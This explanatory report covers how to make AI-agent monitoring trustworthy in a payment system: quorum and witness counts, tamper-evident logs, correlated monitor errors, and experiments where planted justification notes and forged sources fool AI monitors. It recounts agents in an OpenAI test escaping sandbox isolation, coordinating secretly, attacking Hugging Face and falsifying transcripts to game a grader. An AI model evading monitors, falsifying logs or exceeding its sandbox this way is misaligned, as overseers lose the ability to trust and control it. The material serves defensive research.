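If the bank signed each payment record and every monitor could check the signature, a lying monitor could no longer invent payments, but it could still withhold records. Rodríguez and colleagues mention signatures as one way to protect the original records. However, the lying monitors in their proof invent events, so the proof does not directly cover records that every monitor can verify.

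Their main practical example, Chainlink, shows how much damage withholding can do. The network supplies prices to programs on blockchains. A rotating leader collects signed price readings from at least 2t+1 of the network's 3t+1 nodes, and at least t+1 nodes must sign the resulting report. The median reading becomes the price.

*Validity Is Not Enough* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2026) explains how a dishonest leader can omit readings and claim they never arrived. Suppose four nodes report 3,000, 3,010, 3,050 and 3,060 dollars. With an even number of readings, Chainlink takes the higher of the middle two, so the price is 3,050. If the leader leaves out 3,060, the price falls to 3,010, even though every reading in the report is genuine and signed.

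A report may be incomplete for innocent reasons. Zhai and colleagues found that 13.46% of past reports on the price of the cryptocurrency Ether lacked at least one reading, and crashes or slow connections may explain many of these. When they simulated both false readings and selective omission on historical data, dishonest nodes could shift the reported price by up to 8.47%.

Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the problem to insufficient overlap. Each reading starts with one witness, the node that made it. The Ether network has 31 nodes, of which at most ten are assumed to be faulty, so reconstruction would require 21 witnesses per reading. They also write that only the median goes onto the blockchain, but Zhai and colleagues recovered the full lists of included readings from the blockchain. An auditor still lacks the readings that the leader left out.

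Signatures reduce the redundancy needed for some tasks. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, study data that clients write to one group of servers and later read from another. If up to t servers may lie, any two groups must share at least t+1 servers when the data is signed, so that at least one honest server has the latest value. When the data is unsigned, they must share at least 2t+1, so that at least t+1 honest servers return matching copies.

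A signed payment needs more than t+1 witnesses if message delays have no known limit. The following argument for this goes beyond both papers. Suppose 2t monitors witness a signed payment, of which t lie and withhold it and t are honest but slow. Another monitor may receive n−t samples without finding the payment in any of them. It can't keep waiting, because the monitors it hasn't heard from might be liars that will never reply, so it stops without the payment.

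With 2t+1 witnesses, the n−t samples that arrived must include at least one from an honest witness, and a single signed copy is enough. Signing therefore simplifies the protocol but does not reduce the overlap. Malkhi and Reiter get a smaller number because they count only servers that have replied, whereas x also counts witnesses whose samples may not have arrived.

If delays have a known limit, the monitor can wait until every honest sample has arrived. A signed payment then needs only one honest witness, so t+1 witnesses are enough. Unsigned payments still need 2t+1, because the three cases with monitors A to E did not rely on delay.

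The company can also make withheld records easier to notice by numbering them. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, each source numbers its events consecutively, so a monitor that receives events 17 and 19 can detect that 18 is missing. Losing the last event leaves no gap, so each source also regularly reports its highest number so far. In tests on a robot swarm planned by a language model, there were no false all-clears with these reports. Leaving them out reduced traffic by less than 7% and caused false all-clears in 25 of 72 checks.

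Combining numbers with signatures might mean fewer monitors have to see each event, though neither paper analyses this design. The bank could sign and number every payment record, then sign a final count at the end of the day, so the monitors would know exactly which records to wait for. If t+1 monitors received each record and t+1 received the final count, at least one honest monitor would have each item and would eventually deliver it to the rest.

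For the payment company, with t = 2, each payment would need this many witnesses:

| Payment records | No known limit on delays | Known limit on delays |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 5 | 5 |
| Signed | 5 | 3 |
| Signed and numbered, with a signed final count | 3 | 3 |

Even with numbered records, the monitors may not reach a verdict by a fixed deadline. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* proves that if an attacker can suppress evidence and delays have no limit, no monitor can always give a correct and definite verdict on time. Numbering reveals missing records only if the source records all its activity. If the bank's system never records a payment, the numbers have no gap, and the monitors need an independent record, such as the supplier's account statement, to discover the payment.

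## Can the record of what agents did be trusted?

Adding honest monitors does not help if the record they all read is false. In July 2026, agents in a security test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and some of them falsified parts of the record that investigators later used to work out what had happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents.

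That isolation failed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

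Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. So the agents looked for ways to cheat. From a paper about the test, they concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had reached the answer by the wrong route. OpenAI was not running any such check, but the belief gave agents a reason to tamper with the transcripts, and at least a fifth of those in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in doing so. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly a search for clues about the scorer.

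At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contain falsified tool calls. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test like this one. The 7% applies only to agents that used the message board, and it is probably too low even for them, because the AI model that searched the transcripts missed some falsified calls the investigators knew about. An earlier search for deception found none of the falsified calls.

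OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the false results in the transcripts, unless OpenAI is referring to a separate copy of the logs, or only means that agents never rewrote earlier entries. Wijk and colleagues also found no successful rewriting of earlier entries, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publishing their own.

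### What the investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them the transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

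The investigators could not query the model behind most of the attack or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, which excluded the agents' later break-in to its own infrastructure. It could also redact anything non-public, though the investigators state that no redactions mattered to their conclusions except where noted.

Three people had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it described at least one plainly deceptive act too charitably. They saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

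The investigators were more successful at checking whether they had the whole record. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. After receiving a larger set, they picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They traced 93 to an exact action and six more to a likely author, and failed on one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although some of the transcripts had gaps.

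This check worked because the board and the transcripts were two records of the same messages. It could not reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. Some agents also had administrator rights over the system that hosted the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

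### A protected log can store a false entry

Agents could edit the logs inside their own sandboxes, and many did. These edits did not affect the transcripts the investigators used, because a separate mechanism collected those transcripts. The transcripts still contained falsified tool calls, because the data was already false when it was recorded.

A monitor is an independent observer only if the agent can neither change the stored record nor control the program that supplies it. Otherwise, the monitor is relying on the agent's own account. Suppose a payment agent runs on the same machine as the program that connects it to the bank. If the agent takes over that program, it can send 3,000 euros to a fraudster and make the program return a receipt showing a payment of 300 euros to supplier S. The receipt would be false even if the company kept it in a database that nobody could edit. The bank's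 ledger would show the real payment.

OpenAI identified its agents' role in the attack through outside records of this kind. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which also found the name of an OpenAI server.

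Accurate records had been available earlier. On 27 June, responders to another alert found agents using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

### How *PeerReview* exposes a lying node

The agents had trouble trusting records too. Anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. A signature showed that a message came from whoever held a certain key, but nothing tied a new key to a particular agent. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

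*PeerReview* uses signatures to make each participant, or node, keep a log that others can check. It assumes that every node has one key tied to one identity, so a node that is caught cannot return under a new name. The log depends on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint includes the one before it:

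hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ numberₖ ‖ typeₖ ‖ H(contentₖ))

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and the type shows, for example, whether the node sent or received the message. If a node alters entry 15, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one change. A node that has already signed the fingerprint of entry 17 can no longer produce an altered log that matches it.

The system works in five steps:

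1. **Commitment.** A node that sends a message first logs it, then attaches a signed fingerprint of that log entry. The recipient checks the signature, logs the message and returns a signed fingerprint of its own. Each now has proof that the other logged the message. Neither can log a message it never received, because the entry would lack the sender's signature.
2. **Consistency.** Nodes pass the signed fingerprints they collect to the sender's witnesses, a small group of nodes with the job of checking it. A witness asks the node for all the entries these fingerprints cover. If the node has kept a single log, every fingerprint fits on one chain.
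3. **Replay.** The witness starts a trusted copy of the node's program, called the reference implementation, from a saved state. It feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with those in the log.
4. **Challenge.** If a node does not answer, its witnesses mark it as suspected, and correct nodes stop dealing with it. A node that was only slow can clear itself by answering.
5. **Evidence.** A witness that finds a contradiction makes the signed data available to the others, who repeat the check themselves.

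Suppose a budget program may release 10,000 euros a day for supplier S, but releases 8,000 euros to agent A and 5,000 to agent C on the same day. Neither agent can detect the problem alone, because each release is within the limit on its own. But each agent holds a signed fingerprint and passes it to the budget program's witnesses. If the budget program kept a separate log for each agent, no single chain can match both fingerprints. If it kept one log with both releases, the replay fails, because the reference program would have refused the second release. If it refuses to hand over a log, it remains under suspicion.

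An honest node keeps a single log, which matches everything the node has signed and replays correctly, so nobody can produce valid evidence against it. This holds even if all its witnesses are dishonest, because other nodes check the evidence for themselves. Dishonest witnesses can, however, let a node that misbehaved go undetected.

*PeerReview* can expose a fault only if it affects a message that reaches a correct node, directly or through other nodes. If two faulty nodes exchange a message and both leave it out of their logs, the witnesses may never detect it. The system also cannot check facts about the outside world, such as whether a weather station has reported a light breeze as a gale.

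### Detecting a fault or masking it

The alternative to detecting faults is to mask them through replication, as Byzantine fault tolerance does. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, states that masking up to t Byzantine faults takes at least 3t+1 copies, while detecting them takes only t+1 nodes, because the nodes need not agree on anything. With t = 2, masking takes at least seven copies and detection takes three nodes. In *PeerReview*, the three can be the node under audit and two witnesses. If the audited node is faulty, at most one of its witnesses can also be faulty, so the other can expose it.

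Detection also needs less capacity. In a system that masks faults, most of the copies must process a request before the client gets an answer. With detection, one node can answer at once and the others can check its work when they are less busy. In tests of *PeerReview* on file servers with two witnesses each, maximum throughput fell to about a third, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. When the servers postponed their audits, they handled short bursts at almost full speed.

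In a large fleet, a company can use far fewer witnesses if it accepts a small chance of failure. If a tenth of 10,000 nodes may be faulty, guaranteeing every node at least one working witness takes 1,000 witnesses per node. With seven witnesses chosen at random, the chance that all seven are faulty is about one in ten million for any one node, and about one in a thousand that this happens anywhere in the fleet. The real chance would be much higher if witnesses tended to fail together.

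Detection's main drawback is that it comes too late to prevent the fault. *PeerReview* gives dispensing cash from a bank machine as a case where accountability alone is not enough, and a bank transfer can be almost as hard to reverse. The researchers audited nodes every ten seconds in their experiments. An agent sending one payment a second could send ten between audits.

The payment company could use both methods. The gateway is a small deterministic program, so the company can run four copies of it to mask one fault. The company can audit the forty agents afterwards, since the gateway limits what they can do in the meantime. Auditing would also support the masking, because promptly repairing a faulty copy makes it less likely that a second will fail while the first is still in use.

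### Can a witness replay an AI agent?

Because language models sample their words, even an honest agent can fail a strict replay. *PeerReview* can handle some randomness by logging the seed of a program's random-number generator, the starting value that determines all the later numbers. An AI vendor could in principle log the seed for each answer, but the witness would still need the model's weights, the same settings and hardware that produces the same results. The payment company has no access to the weights. The vendor could do the replay, but then it would be auditing itself. An outside auditor could do it under a confidentiality agreement, but would have to run the model again for every answer it checked.

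Even a perfect replay would show only that this model produces this output from these inputs. It would expose a vendor that had secretly switched to a cheaper model or an employee who had edited the answers, but not a fault in the model itself, because the witness's copy would have the same fault. For example, if hidden instructions in an invoice hijacked the original agent, they would also hijack the replayed copy, and the outputs would match.

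*PeerReview* suggests that systems with a formal specification could keep the secure log but check it against written rules instead of replaying it. This suits AI agents much better than replay, because a witness can run the approval monitor or add up a supplier's payments without knowing anything about the model. However, the audit can detect only what the rules cover. *PeerReview* gives the example of a storage network where users choose how much space to contribute. If the rules allow zero, no audit can expose a user who contributes nothing.

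For the payment fleet, this is what the company could and could not prove:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Can the company prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gave two parties conflicting final decisions on one invoice | Both signed messages | Yes |
| An agent left a payment request out of its log | The gateway's copy of the signed request | Yes |
| An agent requested an unapproved payment | The signed request and a complete list of approvals | Yes |
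| No agent made an unapproved payment | An independent record of all payments, and the approvals | Only with that record |
| An invoice was genuine | Confirmation from outside the fleet | Not from the agent's log |
| An agent's assessment of an invoice was honest | None of its messages can establish this | No |

The first row needs the word "final". In a deterministic system, two answers that could not both come from a correct program prove a fault. But a language model can label the same invoice suspicious in the morning and acceptable in the afternoon without being faulty. The company therefore needs a rule that each agent signs only one decision per invoice, so that signing a second, different one is a violation.

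The problem in the last row is harder to fix. An agent that approves an inflated invoice because it has a hidden preference for the supplier could still sign every message, keep a perfect log and follow every rule. An agent that misjudged the price could leave the same record.

### How well do agent logs work in practice?

Developers now offer a range of tamper-evident logs for AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a blockchain-anchored log for agents on long tasks and cites several similar open-source projects. Storing a log's latest fingerprint where the operator cannot alter it makes later edits to the log detectable, but does not ensure that the log is complete.

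*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this with an argument like Ferrando's about sufficient observations. If an agent makes an unapproved payment and never logs it, the signed entries and any fingerprints stored elsewhere stay the same, so no check of them can show that the agent complied.

The paper also cites a test of the harness, the software that runs an agent and usually keeps its log. Researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. The proof would predict the hash chain's failure, since a harness that leaves out an event can build a valid chain from the remaining ones. The outside log's result is encouraging, but with so few cases its true detection rate could still be as low as 90%. An agent that deliberately attacked the outside log might also escape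 detection more often than the planted errors did.

The outside log has the same role as message recipients in *PeerReview*. There, a hash chain stops a node from changing its history unnoticed, but witnesses can detect a message missing from its log only because the recipient kept a signed copy.

Special hardware can provide another kind of evidence through attestation, in which a protected chip signs a fingerprint of the software running on a machine. This could let a vendor prove which model and logging program it was using without revealing the weights. *PeerReview* notes that such platforms can detect modified software but need a trusted operating system and a way to certify hardware and software. Attestation would not reveal a false invoice or a bias in the approved model. If the chip checks the software only at startup, an agent could take control of the machine later without changing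 the fingerprint.

The payment company can check its gateway's log fairly well because every payment also passes through a bank that keeps its own ledger. It can compare the two records each day and investigate any payment that appears in only one. But when an agent deletes files or changes settings on a machine it controls, there may be no outside record to compare. The company would have to create one, for example by making the agent request each change through a separate system that carries it out and logs it.

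## Do several AI monitors fail independently, and how should their approvals be combined?

Even with a reliable record, a company may want several AI monitors to check each payment instead of trusting one. Combining their votes helps only if the monitors make different mistakes. Engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the answer that most of the programs gave.

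*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on about 700 inputs, and six versions never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more of any three versions would have failed together on about 1.5 inputs in a million (three pairs, each with probability 0.0007²). Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* puts the actual figure at about 40. A majority vote among three versions therefore failed about 17 times less often than a single version, but more than twenty times as often as independence predicted.

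Many of the faults behind these shared failures looked unrelated. They were in different parts of the programs but caused failures on the same inputs. Critics, mostly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, replied that stricter development methods would have removed most of the faults. A NASA experiment with 20 versions later found dependent failures too, and one of the critics was in the group that analysed it.

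### Language models share mistakes too

Language models can make the same errors even when different companies train them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Using more accurate models as monitors may therefore make the monitors' errors more alike.

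Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel loses this way. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, against roughly 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates.

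People often disagree on these questions, so the result may be too pessimistic for a clear-cut check, such as whether an account number matches. But it may be too optimistic about attacks, because it covers only ordinary mistakes, and an attacker can choose an input that fools many monitors at once.

### Listing which monitors can fail together

The counts in earlier sections all depend on t, the largest number of faulty monitors. Suppose a company runs seven monitors and sets t = 2, but four of them read the same vendor record. One forged record then produces four wrong verdicts. The company could raise t to 4 and buy two more monitors, since 2t+1 is nine. If the new monitors also read that record, t has to rise to 6.

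With a large t, the company also requires more approvals than it needs, because it is guarding against failures that can't happen. This setting assumes that any four monitors are equally able to fail together, but the real danger comes from the four that share a record.

A fail-prone system replaces the number t with a list of the sets of monitors that may fail at the same time. Any smaller group inside a listed set may fail too. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust [Extended Version]* (2025) traces the idea to Malkhi and Reiter's work on quorums. A kernel is a group of monitors that does not fit inside any listed set, so at least one of its members must be working correctly. If the list contains every group of t monitors, a kernel is any t+1 monitors, which is the first of the three counts given at the start.

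Suppose monitors A and B run the same model, while C and D share nothing with each other or with A and B. The list is then {A, B}, {C} and {D}. Approvals from A and B alone don't form a kernel, because one flaw could explain both. Approvals from A and C do, as do approvals from C and D.

This suggests that the gateway should pay once the approvers form a kernel. For a factual check, such as whether the account matches the record, an approval is right if at least one approver is correct, so this rule never approves a bad payment (safety). It also never blocks a good payment (liveness) if no two listed sets together contain every monitor, because when one listed set fails and rejects a good payment, the remaining monitors still form a kernel.

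Without D, that condition fails. If only C approves, A and B may have wrongly rejected a good payment, or C may be the one faulty monitor and have approved a fraud, and no rule can distinguish the two cases.

### Nine monitors, five of them fooled

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, uses a grid to show how far this can depart from counting votes. For the payment company, three model families each read three sources, which makes nine monitors. An attacker finds a text that fools one family and also forges one source:

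| | Invoice | Vendor record | Supplier's portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| Family 2 | fooled | correct | correct |
| Family 3 | fooled | correct | correct |

Five of the nine monitors approve the fraudulent payment, so it passes a majority vote. Requiring six approvals would stop it, but the same attacker could instead make those five monitors reject a legitimate payment. That payment would then get at most four approvals, and the gateway would block it.

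Giving some monitors more weight doesn't help. There are nine such attacks, one for each combination of a family and a source, and every monitor is fooled by five of them. So however the company distributes the weight, the fooled monitors hold five-ninths of it on average across the nine attacks, and in at least one attack they hold at least that much. If that is enough to approve a payment, the attacker can get a fraud through. If it isn't, the remaining monitors hold even less weight, so they can't approve a good payment on their own either.

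The kernel rule handles all nine attacks. It refuses a payment if one family and one source together could account for every approval, so it refuses the fraud in the table despite the five approvals. If the same five monitors reject a good payment, the four correct ones approve it. Those four cover two families and two sources, and no single family and source together account for all of them, so the gateway pays. Three approvals are enough if they come from three different families reading three different sources.

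With four families and four sources, an attack of this kind fools only seven of sixteen monitors, so a simple majority works again. The company can therefore either make its monitors more varied or use the ones it has more carefully.

### Approving a fraud and blocking a good payment

The grid assumes that an attacker who can make a monitor approve a fraud can also make it reject a good payment, but AI monitors may be much easier to fool in one direction than in the other. Zanolini therefore separately lists the groups of monitors that an attack can make approve a bad payment (the approve-fooled sets) and the groups that an attack can make reject a good one (the reject-fooled sets).

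A safe and live rule exists exactly when no approve-fooled set and reject-fooled set together contain every monitor. This is the cross-cover condition. Consider a pool with two language models and a rule engine, an ordinary program that compares fields. A planted note can persuade both models to reject, and a forged vendor record can fool the engine:

| | Good payment, planted note | Fraud, forged vendor record |
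|---|---|---|
| Model reading the invoice | rejects | rejects |
| Model reading the portal | rejects | rejects |
| Engine reading the vendor record | approves | approves |

The gateway gets the same three verdicts in both cases, but it should pay in the first and refuse in the second. Waiting longer or combining the verdicts with a better formula can't help. If the company replaces one of the models with a second rule engine, the note silences only one monitor. The two engines then approve the good payment using two different sources, and a single forged record could not produce both approvals.

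When the condition holds, one rule that works is to refuse a payment if all the approvers belong to a single approve-fooled set, and to pay otherwise. The company needs only the approve-fooled list to apply this rule, but it needs the other list to find out how often attackers could block its payments.

Two lists can also permit a rule that a single list would exclude. Suppose any one of four monitors might wrongly approve and any two might wrongly reject. Requiring two approvals is then safe and live. A single list would have to include every pair, and because two pairs can cover all four monitors, no rule would be both safe and live.

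### Twelve monitors under attack

Zanolini estimated both lists by attacking real monitors. An agent proposed a payment and attached a free-text justification. Each monitor read the user's request, the payment details, the justification and one of three sources (the invoice e-mail, the company's vendor record or the supplier's portal). Pairing each of four small models with public weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) with each source made twelve monitors. An attack's fooled set was the monitors that gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments the attack targeted.

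The pilot covered 2,200 test cases, with hypotheses and pass marks pre-registered before any model ran. The pre-registered hypothesis was that the fooled sets would behave like the grid, but they did not. When both kinds of mistake were counted, two of the sets together covered all twelve monitors, so under the classical theory no rule can be both safe and live. The planned larger study stopped at that point, as the protocol required.

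The two kinds of mistake had very different patterns. Three sets of readers approved frauds: the four that read the invoice, the four that read the vendor record and the four that read the portal. The sets that blocked good payments had eight to ten members each and included readers of all three sources. Zanolini devised the two-list theory after seeing this, so it needed a test on new data.

The confirmation study, also pre-registered, used new payments and stronger attacks in 6,560 test cases. In 99.9% of the fraud cases, the results again fit the pattern that frauds get through only by way of a source and fool only the monitors that read that source. Texts in the justification almost never persuaded a monitor to approve a fraud. The most effective text worked on 8.3% of the payments used to develop it.

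Blocking good payments was far easier. Zanolini tested 38 justification notes, each aimed at one or two model families. All 38 made Ministral reject at least half of the good payments they targeted, whichever family they were aimed at. 17 had the same effect on Qwen, 9 on Llama and none on Gemma. All twelve monitors read the justification, so these notes could affect monitors that relied on different sources, which forged invoices could not. When Zanolini hid the justification from a copy of the monitors, no model family rejected more than 6.7% of good payments under any of the notes tested. A company that doesn't need its monitors to read the agent's explanations could withhold those explanations from them.

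In the confirmation, sharing a source predicted how often attacks fooled two monitors together. Belonging to the same family did not, and neither did how often the two made the same mistakes on ordinary payments. A company that measures error correlations on normal traffic, as Kohli did with the nine judges, may therefore learn little about which monitors an attacker can fool together.

### Counting sources instead of votes

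If a fraud can fool only the readers of one source, the gateway can pay whenever the approvers include readers of at least two. Zanolini compared this two-source rule with others on attacks held back from the tuning:

| Rule | Good payments blocked | Frauds approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers cover two sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Approvers cover two sources and two families | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Best weighted vote | 7.4% | 0.1% |
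| Kernel rule for one family plus one source | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Any five of twelve | 33.2% | 0.1% |
| Majority | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| All twelve | 99.3% | 0.0% |

The pre-registered test compared the 0.9% with the 7.4%, and the difference passed. Most of the good payments in this sample were under attack, so neither figure predicts how many payments a company would lose on a normal day. The advantage also shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 percentage points in four tests where the notes were aimed at a family left out of the rules' tuning. In three of the four, it fell short of the 5 points set in advance as a meaningful gain.

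The second row shows the downside of guarding against a flaw shared by a whole model family. In one attack, notes silenced every monitor except the three that ran Gemma. Those three read different sources, so the two-source rule allowed payment, but a rule that also requires approvals from two model families blocked it. The extra requirement had no benefit in this experiment, because no text made a whole family approve frauds. If someone found such a text for Gemma, however, the two-source rule would allow the fraudulent payment even if only Gemma monitors approved it.

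The two-source rule also fails when a forged invoice fools the four monitors that read it and one other monitor makes a mistake by chance, because the approvers then cover two sources. This explains the 0.1% of frauds that the rule approved. Requiring two approvers outside any one source eliminated those cases but raised the share of blocked payments to 13.2%.

### The attack that no rule survives

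The confirmation study also predicted that the cross-cover condition would hold for the twelve monitors, but it did not. One note, developed against Gemma, made ten of the twelve reject at least half of the good payments it targeted. The two that still approved, Qwen and Gemma, were both reading the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraudulent payment, so no rule for combining these twelve monitors' approvals can both accept the good payment and reject the fraudulent one. Under the protocol, this made the study's main result negative, and Zanolini reports it as negative.

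In practice, the damage was smaller than the theoretical worst case. For seven of the ten monitors, the note worked only 50% to 65% of the time, so a second source still approved many payments. When a simulated attacker used the most damaging attack available against each rule, the two-source rule blocked 10% of good payments, the weighted vote blocked 60%, and the majority vote blocked all of them.

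Adding a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compared the payment with the vendor record, fixed this failure. The engine reads no free text, so a note can't influence it. Under the Gemma attack, the approvers were now the two invoice readers and the engine, which together cover two sources. The condition held for the enlarged pool and in every random resample of the data used to check its stability. The two-source rule then blocked 0.6% of good payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. The enlarged pool was part of the pre-registered plan, so it wasn't devised in response to the failure.

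A forged record can still cause a rule engine to give the wrong answer. If an attacker forges one source and gets every language model to reject the same payment, a single engine can't keep the rule live. Keeping it live takes three engines that check three independent records, so that two still approve. Zanolini concedes that a company with three such records wouldn't need AI monitors for this check. They are useful where finding the amount requires reading an e-mail or a web page, or where the check is not a comparison of fields.

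### Do stronger models change the picture?

Zanolini later replayed a sample of the pilot's attacks on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, without pre-registering these runs. Every model read each source separately. Forged data fooled all four models, but only when they read the forged source.

These models differed in how they responded to planted notes. DeepSeek rejected 45% of the good payments targeted by notes in the justification, about as bad as the small models. A false notice in a source also led it to approve 22 of 52 frauds, but only when it was reading that source. Opus and Astra ignored every note, and Argon ignored all but one. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma was the smallest of the original four and the hardest to persuade.

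Those attacks had been developed against weaker models, so Zanolini also had other models write new ones for Opus. The stronger writer's attacks fooled Opus in none of 640 verdicts. The weaker writer's attacks got Opus to block 11 good payments out of 320, because the invoice contained a line that looked like a leftover from attempted tampering, even though every field matched. In a follow-up, Opus rejected 30% of good payments whose invoices contained that line, while the other three models rejected none.

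This kind of caution matters most when every monitor has to approve. Suppose a rule engine approves a payment, and two Opus monitors reading the invoice and the portal each reject it with probability 0.3. If the two monitors decide independently, 49% of such payments pass under a unanimity rule and 91% pass under the two-source rule. If they always reject the same payments, 70% pass under either rule.

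For the models that resisted the notes, the two-source rule did no better than a majority vote, since neither made an error in the replay. One forged source can mislead only a third of the monitors in such a pool. For three DeepSeek monitors, both rules blocked 34.5% of good payments, because a single note could persuade all three. Counting sources helps most in a mixed pool, where a note persuades some but not all of the monitors.

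### How far can a company rely on this?

The experiment used synthetic payments and fictional suppliers. Each source was enough to check the whole payment, and the sources were independent by design. Those conditions suit bank details and amounts, but are less suited to many other agent actions. No one has yet repeated the experiment on code changes, for example.

The two-source rule depends on the finding that text can't persuade monitors to approve frauds, which is the finding most likely not to hold. Zanolini cites work by Redwood Research in which optimised text persuaded monitors of coding agents to let harmful actions pass. Zanolini's result also depended on careful instructions to the monitors. Under the first version of the prompt, Llama approved 6 of 20 plain frauds when it read the vendor record, even without an attack. The final prompt asked for a field-by-field comparison, and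 those errors disappeared.

The attackers were also limited. A small model wrote the attacks on the twelve monitors, and the search for attacks on Opus cost about 76 dollars. A fraudster who expects to steal 10,000 euros could afford to try much harder, so zero successes in these tests don't show that a determined attacker would fail.

Finally, the theory assumes an honest gateway that sends every monitor the same copy of the payment. If the agent could show different invoices to different monitors, the two-list condition would no longer be enough. The monitors also check only whether a payment matches the request and the records. If a criminal takes over an employee's account and requests a payment to a supplier already on file, all twelve monitors may correctly report a match.

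### How many sources are really independent?

A rule that counts sources needs a way to tell when two of them are not independent. For each fact, *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts the fewest separate parties an attacker would have to corrupt to affect every piece of evidence. If a national sanctions list copies an entry from the United Nations list, corrupting the UN entry corrupts both, so the two lists count as one source.

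The payment company's three sources may also amount to fewer than three independent ones. The invoice and the portal both come from the supplier, so someone who breaks into the supplier's systems could change the account number in both. The payment would then satisfy the two-source rule and go to the thief. The vendor record gives no protection either if a clerk updates it from the latest invoice.

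Pandey and colleagues looked at how often real evidence has enough independent sources. For about three-quarters of 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions, the evidence appeared to come from one authority, and for only 15% from three or more. None of the 450 software packages they examined had three independent confirmations of where the code came from. Although 16% seemed to have three, two of those confirmations always depended on GitHub.

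Sources, like monitors, need an honest majority, so Pandey and colleagues require three independent sources to outvote a corrupted one. With two, the gateway can detect a disagreement and pass the payment to a person, but it can't determine which source is right. Pandey and colleagues call this rule "agree or escalate". With one source, the company needs something external that it trusts, such as a list of approved accounts combined with a name check at the bank.

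They tested the approach on simulated payments with five language models. In the main test, an attacker corrupted one of five documents, and every model except Claude Opus 4.8 followed the planted instructions. When an agent using one of those four models read all the documents together, it made the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. When the model read each document separately and the gateway compared the results, no wrong payment went through. According to the researchers' own survey, however, most real payments have fewer than five independent documents. The same model also read all five documents in each run, so a systematic error, such as mistaking yen for euros, could have corrupted all five results.

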